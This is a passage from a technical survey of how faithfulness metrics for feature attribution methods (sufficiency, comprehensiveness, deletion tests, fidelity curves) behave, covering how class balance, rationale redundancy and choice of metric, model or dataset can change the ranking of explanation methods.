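A follow-up by Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tried to separate the two possibilities with synthetic data. The researchers planted one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, in random noise. The classes were balanced and differed only in the pattern's strength or length, which was twice as great in class 1. Since the researchers knew where each pattern was, they could check whether the attributions pointed to it. By this measure, the methods did better on class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, so some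 of the difference between classes is real. The degradation score, however, was better for class 0 in six of the eight. Across individual inputs, the two measures were almost unrelated, with average Spearman correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

Baer and colleagues rule out classifier bias toward one class because nearly all the classifiers were over 90% accurate. That argument is weak because accuracy on intact series is poor evidence of which class a network will choose once 20% to 40% of the points are zeros. They also concede that their ground truth may be too strict, since a network could classify correctly from the edges of a pattern alone.

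### How the class mix reverses a ranking

If two methods do well on different classes, the mix of classes in the test set can decide which one ranks first. Suppose method A scores 0.9 on harmless comments and 0.5 on attacks, and method B scores 0.7 and 0.8. If scores are averaged over all comments, A ranks first when more than 60% of the comments are harmless, and B ranks first when fewer than 60% are.

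| Test set | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% harmless, 10% attacks | **0.86** | 0.71 |
| 50% harmless, 50% attacks | 0.70 | **0.75** |

Both rows use the same model, explanations and metric. A leads when harmless comments make up more than 60% of the test set, and B leads below that. A method that is ahead on every class stays ahead at any mix, so label balance can change a ranking only when different methods lead on different classes.

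A split of this kind occurs in the synthetic time series. In one dataset, both classes have a rising trend, which is steeper in class 1. The table gives the degradation scores for InceptionTime when values are replaced with zeros. Baer and colleagues tested on classes of equal size, and the last column shows their results reweighted to a test set with 90% of its examples in class 0.

| Method | Class 0 | Class 1 | Equal classes | 90% class 0 |
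|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.011 | 0.718 | **0.35** | 0.06 |
| Feature Occlusion | 0.027 | 0.627 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Gradients | 0.207 | 0.426 | 0.32 | **0.23** |

The deletion test's order of all three methods reverses when the mix changes from equal classes to 90% class 0. The gaps at equal classes are small enough to be noise, but plain gradients have a larger lead at the uneven mix. On the measure that uses the planted trend's known position, Integrated Gradients is best on both classes, so it would rank first at any mix. The deletion test would rank it last at 90% class 0.

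The reweighting keeps the network fixed. If the training data were also 90% class 0, the network would probably change, and so would the class scores. There is little direct evidence on how much they would change. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), a study of frost prediction, leaves the effect of varying the class ratio to future work.

A pooled score still depends on the label mix after normalising by the null difference. In the example with two comments, moving from 90% harmless comments to equal classes lowers average raw sufficiency from 0.95 to 0.89 and raises average normalised sufficiency from 0.08 to 0.38. Normalising makes each class's score more meaningful, but someone still has to decide how much each class counts.

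The right weights depend on who needs the explanations. A website that explains its decisions only to people whose comments it removes should use only the scores for attacks. Equal weights suit a researcher who cares about both classes equally, while someone who wants to know the expected quality of the next explanation should weight the classes by their natural mix. Publishing the score for each class would serve all of them and would take no extra runs of the model.

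Researchers already account for label balance when they score classifiers' predictions. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares hate-speech classifiers by an F1 score that gives each class equal weight, so that a common class can't dominate. But in the same table, it reports two versions each of comprehensiveness and sufficiency with no breakdown by class.

### Limits of the correction

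The normalised scores are least reliable for the class that the model favours, where they are most needed. The harmless comment has a null difference of 0.03, so a rationale that raised the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.96 would raise normalised sufficiency from 0 to 0.33. The same 0.01 change would move the attack's score by 0.012. When the empty input gets the same confidence as the full one, the formula divides zero by zero.

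Carton and colleagues found that a logistic regression model trained on short film-review snippets was rarely confident, often giving its predicted class a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. This made the null differences small, so the human rationales got very high normalised scores. For example, if the full text gives 0.60 and an empty input gives 0.50, a rationale whose removal lowers the output to 0.50 gets a perfect comprehensiveness of 1, although the model's confidence fell by only 0.10. Dividing a class's average comprehensiveness by its average null difference would be more stable than averaging the ratios for individual inputs, because inputs with tiny null differences would then have little effect.

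Carton and colleagues set normalised scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. This clipping discards information, as it does with their raw scores, and can bias an average. If a rationale has no real effect but the output fluctuates slightly, the upward fluctuations count as positive scores and the downward ones as zero, so the average is above zero. Carton and colleagues found that clipping made little practical difference to the raw scores, but small denominators magnify these fluctuations in the normalised scores.

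A third weakness is that the empty input is an extreme out-of-distribution input. Papers also construct it differently. Carton and colleagues delete every word and keep only the markers that the network expects around a text. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopts their formulas but uses a sequence of zeros as the empty input, as does *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024). A network may respond differently to these two inputs, which would change the null difference. Normalized AOPC doesn't need the empty input as a reference point because it uses the best and worst possible scores on each input, but those scores also come from altered inputs.

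Averaging several inputs reduces the dependence on a single odd one. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for prompted language models that averages the class probabilities for "N/A", a mask token and an empty string. It then divides each prediction by these averages and rescales it to sum to 1. In the example with two comments, the average might be 0.95 for "harmless" and 0.05 for "attack". The harmless comment's 0.98 would become 0.72, and an input with no content would get 0.50 for each class.

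A model's lean on an empty input may also differ from its lean on a text with a few words missing. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier of brain scans that shifts towards "healthy" as black patches cover irrelevant parts of the image, even while the tumour stays visible. They measure the shift by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered and on original inputs:

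$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here *p*_c is the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q*_c is the same share for altered inputs. The result is 0 if the shares stay the same and 0.37 if "healthy" predictions rise from 50% to 90%. The bias varies with the fraction of the input that is missing, so a baseline measured with the whole input removed can be wrong for a test that removes a fifth of it.

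Their correction applies a linear adjustment to the model's output scores just before they become probabilities. They fit it so that predictions on altered inputs match those on the original inputs, preferably with a separate adjustment for each fraction of the input removed. For two classes, each adjustment has only six parameters. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often by more than retraining the model did. On the brain scans, it also improved the sufficiency of both LIME and SHAP.

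The improvement in sufficiency is hard to interpret. The adjustment trains the model to keep its prediction when features are missing, which could improve sufficiency for any explanation, including a random one. It also produces a different model. If a hospital uses the original model to make a diagnosis, a faithful explanation of the adjusted model may not be faithful to the original.

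## How length, redundancy and dependence in rationales affect scores

Scores also depend on how the evidence is spread through a text. Carton and colleagues made the first systematic check of how human rationales score on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using six datasets and four types of model, and found that they often score poorly. This weakens the case for using human rationales as a fixed standard for ranking methods.

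Three of their examples fail for different reasons. Higher is better for both scores.

- A claim in FEVER gives the year in which an album came out. The human rationale leaves out the album's title, and the remaining words prove little without it. Sufficiency is 0.005.
- A Wikipedia comment contains two personal attacks, but the annotator marked only one. That attack alone supports the prediction, so sufficiency is 1.0. Removing it leaves the other attack in place, so comprehensiveness is 0.001.
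- In e-SNLI, one sentence has a man who "sits" on a couch and the other has him "laying" down on it. A person can see the contradiction from those two words, but the model had not learned it. Sufficiency is 0.002.

### Scores that change with the model

Three of the datasets involve judging a single text, and the other three involve judging how a document relates to a claim, question or second sentence.

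| Dataset | Task type | Text length (words) | Rationale length (words) | Average share of text | Unit marked | Meant to be complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Single text | 51.8 | 6.5 | 19.1% | Word | Yes |
| SST | Single text | 19.3 | 6.5 | 34.6% | Word | Yes |
| Movie Reviews | Single text | 774.3 | 82.4 | 11.3% | Word | No |
| MultiRC | Document and query | 321.7 | 69.8 | 22.9% | Sentence | Yes |
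| FEVER | Document and query | 320.7 | 53.6 | 24.0% | Sentence | No |
| e-SNLI | Document and query | 21.3 | 5.0 | 25.2% | Word | Yes |

Some entries in the last column are uncertain. DeYoung and colleagues list FEVER's rationales as more or less complete. Carton and colleagues mark MultiRC as complete in their table but call it incomplete when they discuss the results. The SST rationales come from people only indirectly. People rated the sentiment of every phrase, and an algorithm then selected each phrase rated more strongly than any phrase inside it.

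Carton and colleagues scored these human rationales on logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees), an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word) and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but the rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests in five of the six datasets. Comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, at 0.3 to 0.5, and very low for the two simpler models. Part of the gap in sufficiency comes from differences in scale, because dividing by the null difference largely removes the simpler models' advantage.

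The scores also kept changing during training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but sufficiency on FEVER continued to fluctuate, and comprehensiveness on MultiRC did not peak when accuracy did. Most of the changes were small, but Carton and colleagues warn that they could still decide a close comparison between two explanation methods, so a ranking could depend on when a researcher stops training.

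### Insufficient rationales that raise accuracy

A low sufficiency score could mean that the model gets more answers wrong, or only that it is less confident in the same answers. To find out, Carton and colleagues compared RoBERTa's accuracy under three regimes:

1. Train on full texts and test on full texts.
2. Train on full texts and test on rationales alone, as the usual sufficiency test does.
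3. Train on rationales alone and test on rationales alone.

They expected the first regime to do best on every dataset, since the model gets all the information and the test texts resemble the training texts. On four of the six datasets, at least one of the other regimes did better. Under the second regime, accuracy fell sharply on e-SNLI, where sufficiency was 0.77, but rose on MultiRC, where sufficiency was 0.85. Accuracy also fell on SST, although its sufficiency was almost the same as MultiRC's.

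This can happen because sufficiency uses the model's prediction on the full text as its reference, and that prediction may be wrong. *What to Learn, and How*, a follow-up by Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), includes a MultiRC story about Susan, who calls all five of her friends. The question is how many people she called. A model that selected its own words from the story rejected the answer "5", but accepted it when given only the human rationale. Suppose another model gives "false" a probability of 0.60 on the full story and 0.20 on the human rationale. Sufficiency is then 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, although the rationale corrected the model's mistake. A rationale that preserved the mistake by keeping the probability at 0.60 would have scored 1.

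The lower score is correct for a faithfulness test, because a rationale that changes the model's answer is a poor account of how the model reached its original answer, even if the evidence it contains is good. The mismatch supports Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness against human rationales.

The follow-up repeated the second regime with BERT on three datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy on full text | Accuracy on human rationale alone |
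|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |

Some of the loss on e-SNLI probably comes from the strange input rather than from missing evidence. Replacing the unmarked words with mask tokens gave lower accuracy than deleting them on all three datasets. Training BERT on both full texts and rationales made the two procedures nearly equivalent and raised accuracy on e-SNLI rationales to almost 100%. That figure is suspiciously high because the marking rules in e-SNLI differ by label, so the choice of marked words can give the label away. Carton and colleagues (2021) conclude that the accuracy of a model trained only on full texts understates how useful the rationales are, and that the accuracy of one also trained on rationales overstates it.

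Accuracy and sufficiency also diverged in a larger comparison, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), which scored human rationales with four small language models on six datasets. The models tended to be right more often on the texts with the least sufficient rationales. In detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics, a BERT model was right 62 percentage points more often on the least sufficient tenth of texts than on the most sufficient tenth. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that the score reflects how the surrounding words interact with the rationale. But some of the effect comes from their formula, which uses the probability of the correct label. When a model is wrong on the full text, that probability is already low and can't fall much further, so the rationale looks sufficient.

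### Fidelity curves

Neither score shows whether a rationale is concise, since even the whole text would do well on both. Carton and colleagues therefore examined how the scores fall as a rationale loses words, and called the results fidelity curves. They construct them as follows:

1. Choose a fraction of the rationale's words at random, starting with 5%.
2. Take those words out of the rationale, so that they count as part of the remaining text.
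3. Compute the normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the shortened rationale.
4. Repeat with other random choices and average the results.
5. Increase the fraction by five percentage points and start again, until the rationale is empty.

Carton and colleagues use "redundancy" for cases where several words carry the same evidence. A rationale can omit one of these words and stay sufficient, but its comprehensiveness falls quickly because the omitted word still supports the prediction. They use "dependency" for cases where words support the prediction only in combination. Omitting one of these words makes the rationale insufficient, but comprehensiveness stays high because the omitted word can't support the prediction alone.

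The table gives all four of their patterns, with a toy model for each. Every toy rationale consists of *x*₁ and *x*₂, both scores start at 1, and the last two columns give their averages after removing one of the two features at random.

| Pattern | Expected fall in sufficiency | Expected fall in comprehensiveness | Toy model | Sufficiency after the cut | Comprehensiveness after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
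| Redundancy | Slow | Fast | *x*₁ OR *x*₂ | 1.0 | 0 |
| Dependency | Fast | Slow | *x*₁ AND *x*₂ | 0 | 1.0 |
| Brevity (every word counts) | Fast | Fast | 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Irrelevance (padding) | Slow | Slow | *x*₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Redundancy and dependency behave as Carton and colleagues expect, but the toy models for brevity and irrelevance give identical results. When a model adds up its features, each useful word has the same chance of being kept after random removal, whether or not the rationale also contains irrelevant words. If the rationale's score is *S* before removal, the average after losing a fraction *r* of its words is (1 − *r*)*S* in both cases. Azzolin and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in the graph metric that deletes edges at random.

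On the real datasets, the curves for Movie Reviews, WikiAttack and SST show redundancy, most clearly for Movie Reviews. The curves for e-SNLI and MultiRC show dependency. This makes sense, since a reviewer may express the same opinion many times, while a MultiRC question requires facts from several sentences.

FEVER is harder to classify. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency curves both fall fast, which indicates brevity according to the paper's table. But the text attributes the fast fall in comprehensiveness to irrelevance, which would also require a slow fall in sufficiency. The toy models suggest that random cuts may be unable to distinguish brevity from irrelevance.

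The curves may also exaggerate dependency in MultiRC and FEVER, because annotators marked whole sentences but the procedure removes single words. A network may get little from a sentence with half its words missing. The unit of deletion also matters in the reasoning that language models write before an answer, where *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found more redundancy when deleting single sentences than when deleting paragraphs.

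### Short and complete rationales change places

Longer rationales usually score better. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, both normalised scores tended to rise with length for every explanation method, and even for randomly selected words. A benchmark therefore has to limit or penalise length, and either choice can favour different methods on different tasks.

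Suppose one method returns only the strongest piece of evidence and another returns all of it. The table shows their scores on the toy models for redundancy and dependency, with a penalty of 0.1 for each feature in the rationale. Higher scores are better.

| Text | Score | Short rationale: *x*₁ | Complete rationale: *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Sufficiency | **0.9** | 0.8 |
| Redundant | Comprehensiveness | −0.1 | **0.8** |
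| Dependent | Sufficiency | −0.1 | **0.8** |
| Dependent | Comprehensiveness | **0.9** | 0.8 |

On sufficiency, the short method scores better on the redundant text and the complete method scores better on the dependent one. Comprehensiveness gives the opposite ranking on each text. A benchmark that uses either score alone would therefore rank different methods first for film reviews and reading comprehension, even if both methods worked equally well on both tasks. Averaging the two scores avoids the reversal in this example, giving 0.4 for the short method and 0.8 for the complete one on both texts.

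A fixed length like ERASER's has a different drawback. If the limit were one feature, no method could return the complete evidence in either toy model. Whichever feature a method chose, comprehensiveness would be zero on the redundant text and sufficiency would be zero on the dependent one.

Experiments with real methods match this pattern only loosely. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) compares fixed-length rationales with rationales whose length varies by text. To choose the length for each text, the procedure tries different lengths up to the fixed one and keeps the rationale whose removal changes the output most. The ranges below cover six explanation methods, and a ratio below 1 means that the shorter rationales scored worse.

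| Dataset | Average text length (words) | Fixed share of text | Average share when length varies | Ratio of sufficiency scores | Ratio of comprehensiveness scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 18 | 20% | 16% | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| AG-News | 36 | 20% | 16% | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| MultiRC | 305 | 20% | 15% | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 363 | 10% | 7% | 0.8 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 |

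Shortening rationales lowered comprehensiveness more on SST, where the evidence is redundant, and lowered sufficiency more on MultiRC, where it is dependent, as the toy models predict. But if the procedure can choose the full fixed length, it should hardly ever lower comprehensiveness. The drops on SST suggest that the search excluded that length, which would matter far more in an 18-word text than in a 305-word one. If so, text length could explain the pattern as well as redundancy does.

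Chrysostomou and Aletras also found that rankings reversed at a fixed rationale length of 20%. LIME was more comprehensive than scaled attention (attention weights multiplied by their gradients) on MultiRC but less comprehensive on SST. They used RoBERTa for one dataset and BERT for the other, so the reversal may be due to the model rather than the task.

Carton and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of leaving evidence out more directly, by randomly removing words from human rationales for MultiRC. BERT was more accurate on the rationales than on the full texts until the rationales had lost about 40% of their words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less. On this task, a method that returns too little evidence will lose more accuracy than one that returns too much.

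Repetition within a rationale can also distort a ranking. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* gives the example of a medical abstract about the drug aliskiren. DeepLift, which compares the network's internal activity with a reference state, filled much of the permitted length with repeats of the drug's name and of words like "from" and "in". A random selection covered more distinct words and got a slightly higher comprehensiveness score, 0.853 against 0.813.

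### Redundancy in clinical and language models

In cancer reports, much of the evidence can lie outside the human rationale. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, used 99,125 rationales in which specialists had marked the evidence for where a cancer started, covering about 4% of the text. A classifier trained on full reports was 88.5% accurate, one trained on reports without the marked words was 88.1% accurate, and one trained on the rationales alone was only 80.1% accurate. All three were tested on full reports, which put the last one at a disadvantage. Sufficiency was similar to what Carton and colleagues reported in 2020, but comprehensiveness was lower, as expected if the rest of the report repeats much of the evidence.

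The difference between task types also appears in language models. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models and measured how often a prediction changed when they masked the human-marked words and, for comparison, when they masked the entire input. Each cell gives the two percentages in that order.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
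|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 50 / 69 | 50 / 57 | 51 / 81 |
| FEVER | 19 / 23 | 14 / 19 | 18 / 30 |
| MedicalBios | 14 / 85 | 20 / 73 | 22 / 73 |

Masking the human-marked words has 61% to 87% of the effect of masking everything on e-SNLI and FEVER, but only 17% to 30% on MedicalBios, a set of short biographies to sort by medical occupation. The raw percentages, which are not scaled this way, look similar for FEVER and MedicalBios. A biography usually contains many clues to a person's occupation, so the low MedicalBios figures fit the redundancy that Carton and colleagues found in single-text tasks. However, MedicalBios has only 100 annotated texts.

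Redundancy depends on the model as well as the text. Masking the human-marked words in MedicalBios changed 41% to 50% of predictions before fine-tuning and 14% to 22% after. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning led the models to use more clues from the other words. Kamp and colleagues also found large differences between models of similar size. Human rationales were generally insufficient for BERT, while ModernBERT on average gave the correct label a higher probability with the rationale alone than with the full text.

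### Task type or annotation

Carton and colleagues caution that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of task type from that of annotation instructions or other dataset features. For example, all three of their single-text datasets have rationales made of words or phrases, while two of the three document-and-query datasets have rationales made of whole sentences. The third, e-SNLI, has word-level rationales.

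The annotation rule affects scores even within one task. Kamp and colleagues used a hate-speech dataset in which several people had marked each text. They made one set of rationales from the words any annotator marked and another from the words all of them marked. The rationales in the first set were longer and were more sufficient for all four networks, although the texts and labels were the same.

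The instructions given to annotators may also affect how well written explanations stand alone. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) compared models that received only a human-written explanation with models that also received the input. Adding the input raised accuracy by 5% to 12% on CoS-E but by only 1% on e-SNLI, probably because e-SNLI's instructions asked annotators to write explanations that make sense on their own.

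Carton and colleagues conclude that "one-size-fits-all fidelity benchmarks might be problematic" and that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. The results from language models support these conclusions, because the rank of human rationales changed with training. After fine-tuning, in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, masking the human-marked words changed more predictions than masking the same number of words chosen by any explanation method. The other two were a tie and a loss. Before fine-tuning, masking the human-marked words in FEVER changed fewer predictions than masking random words for all three models.

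## Whether method rankings hold across datasets and models

Label balance and the spread of evidence through a text are both reasons to expect rankings of explanation methods to change between settings. To find out how often they change, researchers have to run the same methods in many settings and score them the same way.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, made an early attempt with text. They explained three kinds of network (a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT) on three tasks (e-SNLI, film reviews and the sentiment of tweets), which gives nine settings. To measure faithfulness, they masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, most important first, and recorded how far the network's performance fell. They also measured four other properties, such as agreement with human rationales, and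 averaged all five on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Four different methods had the best average in at least one setting. These are some of the averages:

| Network and task | LIME | Gradient × input (length) | Gradient × input (mean) | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | **0.809** | 0.796 | 0.364 | 0.201 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.604 | **0.676** | 0.432 | 0.517 |
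| BERT, tweets | 0.553 | **0.754** | 0.307 | 0.185 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.759 | **0.820** | 0.432 | 0.166 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 0.233 | **0.685** | 0.481 | 0.343 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.630 | **0.693** | 0.441 | 0.225 |

LIME has the best average of all the methods on e-SNLI with BERT, but it scores below random on film reviews with the LSTM. That LSTM was a poor classifier, with an F1 score of 0.567, so LIME's low score may be due as much to the network as to LIME.

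The two columns for gradient × input differ only in how they combine the attributions within each word. A network represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers, and gradient methods produce an attribution for each number. To get one attribution per word, a researcher can take the L2 norm of these attributions (the square root of the sum of their squares) or their mean. With BERT, gradient × input ranks in the top two of nine on every task when the norm is used, and seventh, eighth or last when the mean is used. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that taking the mean smooths out the differences between words.

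They conclude that gradient-based methods, as a family, were the most faithful on all three tasks and networks. This result was more consistent than the ranking of individual methods.

Other researchers at the time tried to judge methods by whether their attributions agreed. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared attributions across several networks and tasks and found that the methods mostly disagreed. A follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), argued that researchers should stop evaluating attention by its rank correlation with other methods. Agreement with any one method is not evidence of quality if the methods disagree with each other.

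### Meta-Rank's 26 settings

The most direct test of whether rankings transfer was run on image classifiers. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares eight methods: plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (which passes only positive gradients back through the network), deconvolution (an older, related method) and Guided Grad-CAM (which combines guided backpropagation with a Grad-CAM heat map).

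| Dataset | Content | Categories | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWPU-RESISC45 | Land seen from above | 45 | 5 |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 101 | 3 |
| ImageNet | Objects and animals | 1,000 | 3 |
| Places-365 | Scenes | 365 | 2 |

Duan and colleagues used six convolutional architectures and removed pixels in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. They ran 26 of the 48 possible combinations and scored each method by how quickly the network's accuracy fell as pixels disappeared.

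They then took three networks and three datasets and changed one factor at a time, counting a Spearman correlation above 0.8 as strong.

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of removal | 9 | 0 |

Both strong correlations between architectures are for ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on the food photographs, one for each order of removal.

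With eight methods, the top method can change even when two rankings are strongly correlated. If the top method drops to fourth place and the other seven keep their order, the correlation is 0.86. If it drops to fifth, the correlation is 0.76, which no longer counts as strong. But two unrelated rankings would reach 0.64 only about one time in twenty, so a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 still means that the ranking in one setting gives some information about the ranking in another. The table therefore shows that rankings rarely transfer closely, but not that they are unrelated.

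Some methods' rankings changed a lot between models or datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the worst method for Inception-v4 on ImageNet but did much better for ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on the same images. Guided backpropagation did very well for VGG-19 on ImageNet but came third from last for the same model on the food dataset.

Rankings were much steadier within one training run. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the aerial images. For both orders of removal, the final ranking differed by a single change from those at 100 and 150 passes, and by slightly more from the one at 50. This makes it less likely that a ranking depends on when training stops, a concern Carton and colleagues raised about human rationales. But successive versions of one network have much in common, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained separately.

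### A better way to remove pixels

Duan and colleagues checked whether rankings change because the deletion test is flawed, and whether a better test would make them agree. They used ROAD ("remove and debias"), a procedure by Rong and colleagues. Blanking out pixels leaves a mask whose shape can reveal the class, so ROAD instead fills the gaps with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. In earlier experiments, this had made the two orders of removal produce consistent rankings.

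Duan and colleagues applied ROAD to ResNet-18 on the aerial images and Inception-v4 on the food photographs, with both orders of removal. None of the six correlations between the four resulting rankings was strong. Two of the six compare the orders of removal on the same network, where ROAD was supposed to make the rankings agree. The other four change the dataset and the architecture together, so they can't show which caused the disagreement. Four rankings are also too few to rule out that ROAD helps elsewhere.

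### Changing the data or the model

When Meta-Rank changes the dataset, it also changes the model. VGG-19 trained on food and VGG-19 trained on ImageNet share an architecture but have different weights. The 5 strong correlations out of 18 therefore reflect both new images and new weights. Changing the data alone requires keeping the same trained network and changing its inputs. Baer and colleagues did this with reweighted time series, and a different mix of classes reversed the order of three methods.

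Changing only the model is easier. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on each of two tabular datasets and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the lowest. This left 16 models that predict California house prices and 27 that predict red wine quality. Such a group of almost equally accurate models is called a Rashomon set.

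For each model, Spieker and colleagues shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount, recorded how far the prediction moved, and correlated these movements with the sizes of the attributions. LIME scored higher than SHAP on both tasks:

| Task | SHAP | LIME | Range across models, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Wine quality | 0.290 | 0.313 | 0.20 to 0.35 |

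On house prices, the gap between LIME and SHAP is about as wide as the whole range of SHAP's scores, so LIME probably led on most of the 16 models. All 16 use boosting (many small decision trees added together), so they differ only mildly. On wine quality, the gap is only 0.023, and the order could easily differ from one model to the next. The test also used just 50 inputs per task.

Equally accurate models can also receive different explanations. On house price data, SHAP gave different top features for 10% of model pairs, compared with 3% for LIME. If these differences reflected the models' behaviour, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. This was not true in 76% of the cases for SHAP and 72% for LIME. Switching models can therefore change the explanation without a matching change in behaviour.

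*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations on five tabular datasets. It combined three methods (Integrated Gradients and two approximations of SHAP, Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP) with four baselines: the median of each feature, a sample of the training data, the nearest neighbours of the input, and inputs from the opposite class. By two of its three metrics, Deep SHAP came first on two datasets, Integrated Gradients on two and Kernel SHAP on one.

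The choice of baseline had a more consistent effect than the choice of method. By either of these two metrics, explanations with an opposite-class baseline took eleven of the fifteen top-three places across the five datasets, and those with a training-data baseline took the other four. A practitioner could reasonably use the same baseline on a new tabular dataset, but would have less reason to use the same method.

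### Changing the metric

Barr and colleagues' results show some agreement between metrics, although they conclude that there is little consensus. The two metrics above are PGI, which adds noise to the top features, and ablation, which disturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. Both rank the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five datasets, but their rankings differ further down.

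The third metric, bottleneck distance, usually selects different methods from the other two. It compares the overall shapes of the sets of explanations and selects the set closest to the rest. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it has no built-in notion of faithfulness and will probably select a bad set if most of the candidates are bad. Its disagreement with the other two metrics is therefore weak evidence that measures of faithfulness conflict.

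PGI rankings can also depend on a benchmark's choice of *k*, the number of top features that receive noise. Barr and colleagues varied *k* while comparing baselines for Integrated Gradients, which they used to explain one network on a spam email dataset. The opposite-class baseline scored best for *k* up to 11, the training-data baseline from 12 to 41, and the median baseline above 41.

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2024), Gevaert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for images. They found that different metrics seem to measure different properties of an attribution, and that results on one dataset may not generalise to others.

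In a larger study of tabular data, the ranking of methods clearly reversed between two metrics. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 datasets with three types of model. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average value and uses the change in output as the attribution. The researchers divided the results into twenty groups, according to the model's F1 score and whether all the models classified the inputs correctly or all got them wrong. The Faithfulness Estimate metric correlates the attributions with the changes in output when single features are replaced. The Selectivity metric replaces features one after another, most important first. The table counts the groups in which each method had the better average.

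| Metric | Feature Ablation best of three | SHAP better than LIME | LIME better than SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Selectivity | 14 | 5 | 14 |

For the same models, inputs and explanations, the two metrics rank LIME and SHAP in opposite orders in every group but one, where the methods tie on Selectivity. LIME's lead on Selectivity is slight, never more than 0.033.

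Feature Ablation's perfect record on Faithfulness Estimate is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears, because the method works like the metric. LIME similarly resembles the deletion tests in ERASER and M4. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge Feature Ablation's similarity to the metric and recommend Selectivity for a fairer comparison.

The averages also hide variation between datasets. Among models with an F1 score of 65% to 70%, on inputs that all models classified correctly, LIME's Faithfulness Estimate ranged from −0.34 to 0.98 (higher is better), and SHAP's from 0.08 to 0.93. LIME had the higher maximum even though SHAP scored higher on average.

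Metrics agree more when they share a procedure. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen explanation methods on scanned documents such as forms, receipts and letters. It used eight datasets, four transformer models and seventeen metrics across three tasks (classifying a document, labelling its words and answering questions about it). The method rankings from five of the faithfulness metrics (AOPC, ABPC, sufficiency, Faithfulness Estimate and faithfulness correlation) correlated strongly with each other. A sixth metric, which checks whether the attributions of random groups of features add up to the change in output, correlated with those five at about 0.5 to 0.65.

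Shanklin and colleagues proved that metrics like these can rank explanations in opposite orders, and these correlations suggest that they often don't in practice. But Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacement values and feature grouping for all six, which removed differences that caused some of the reversals in other studies.

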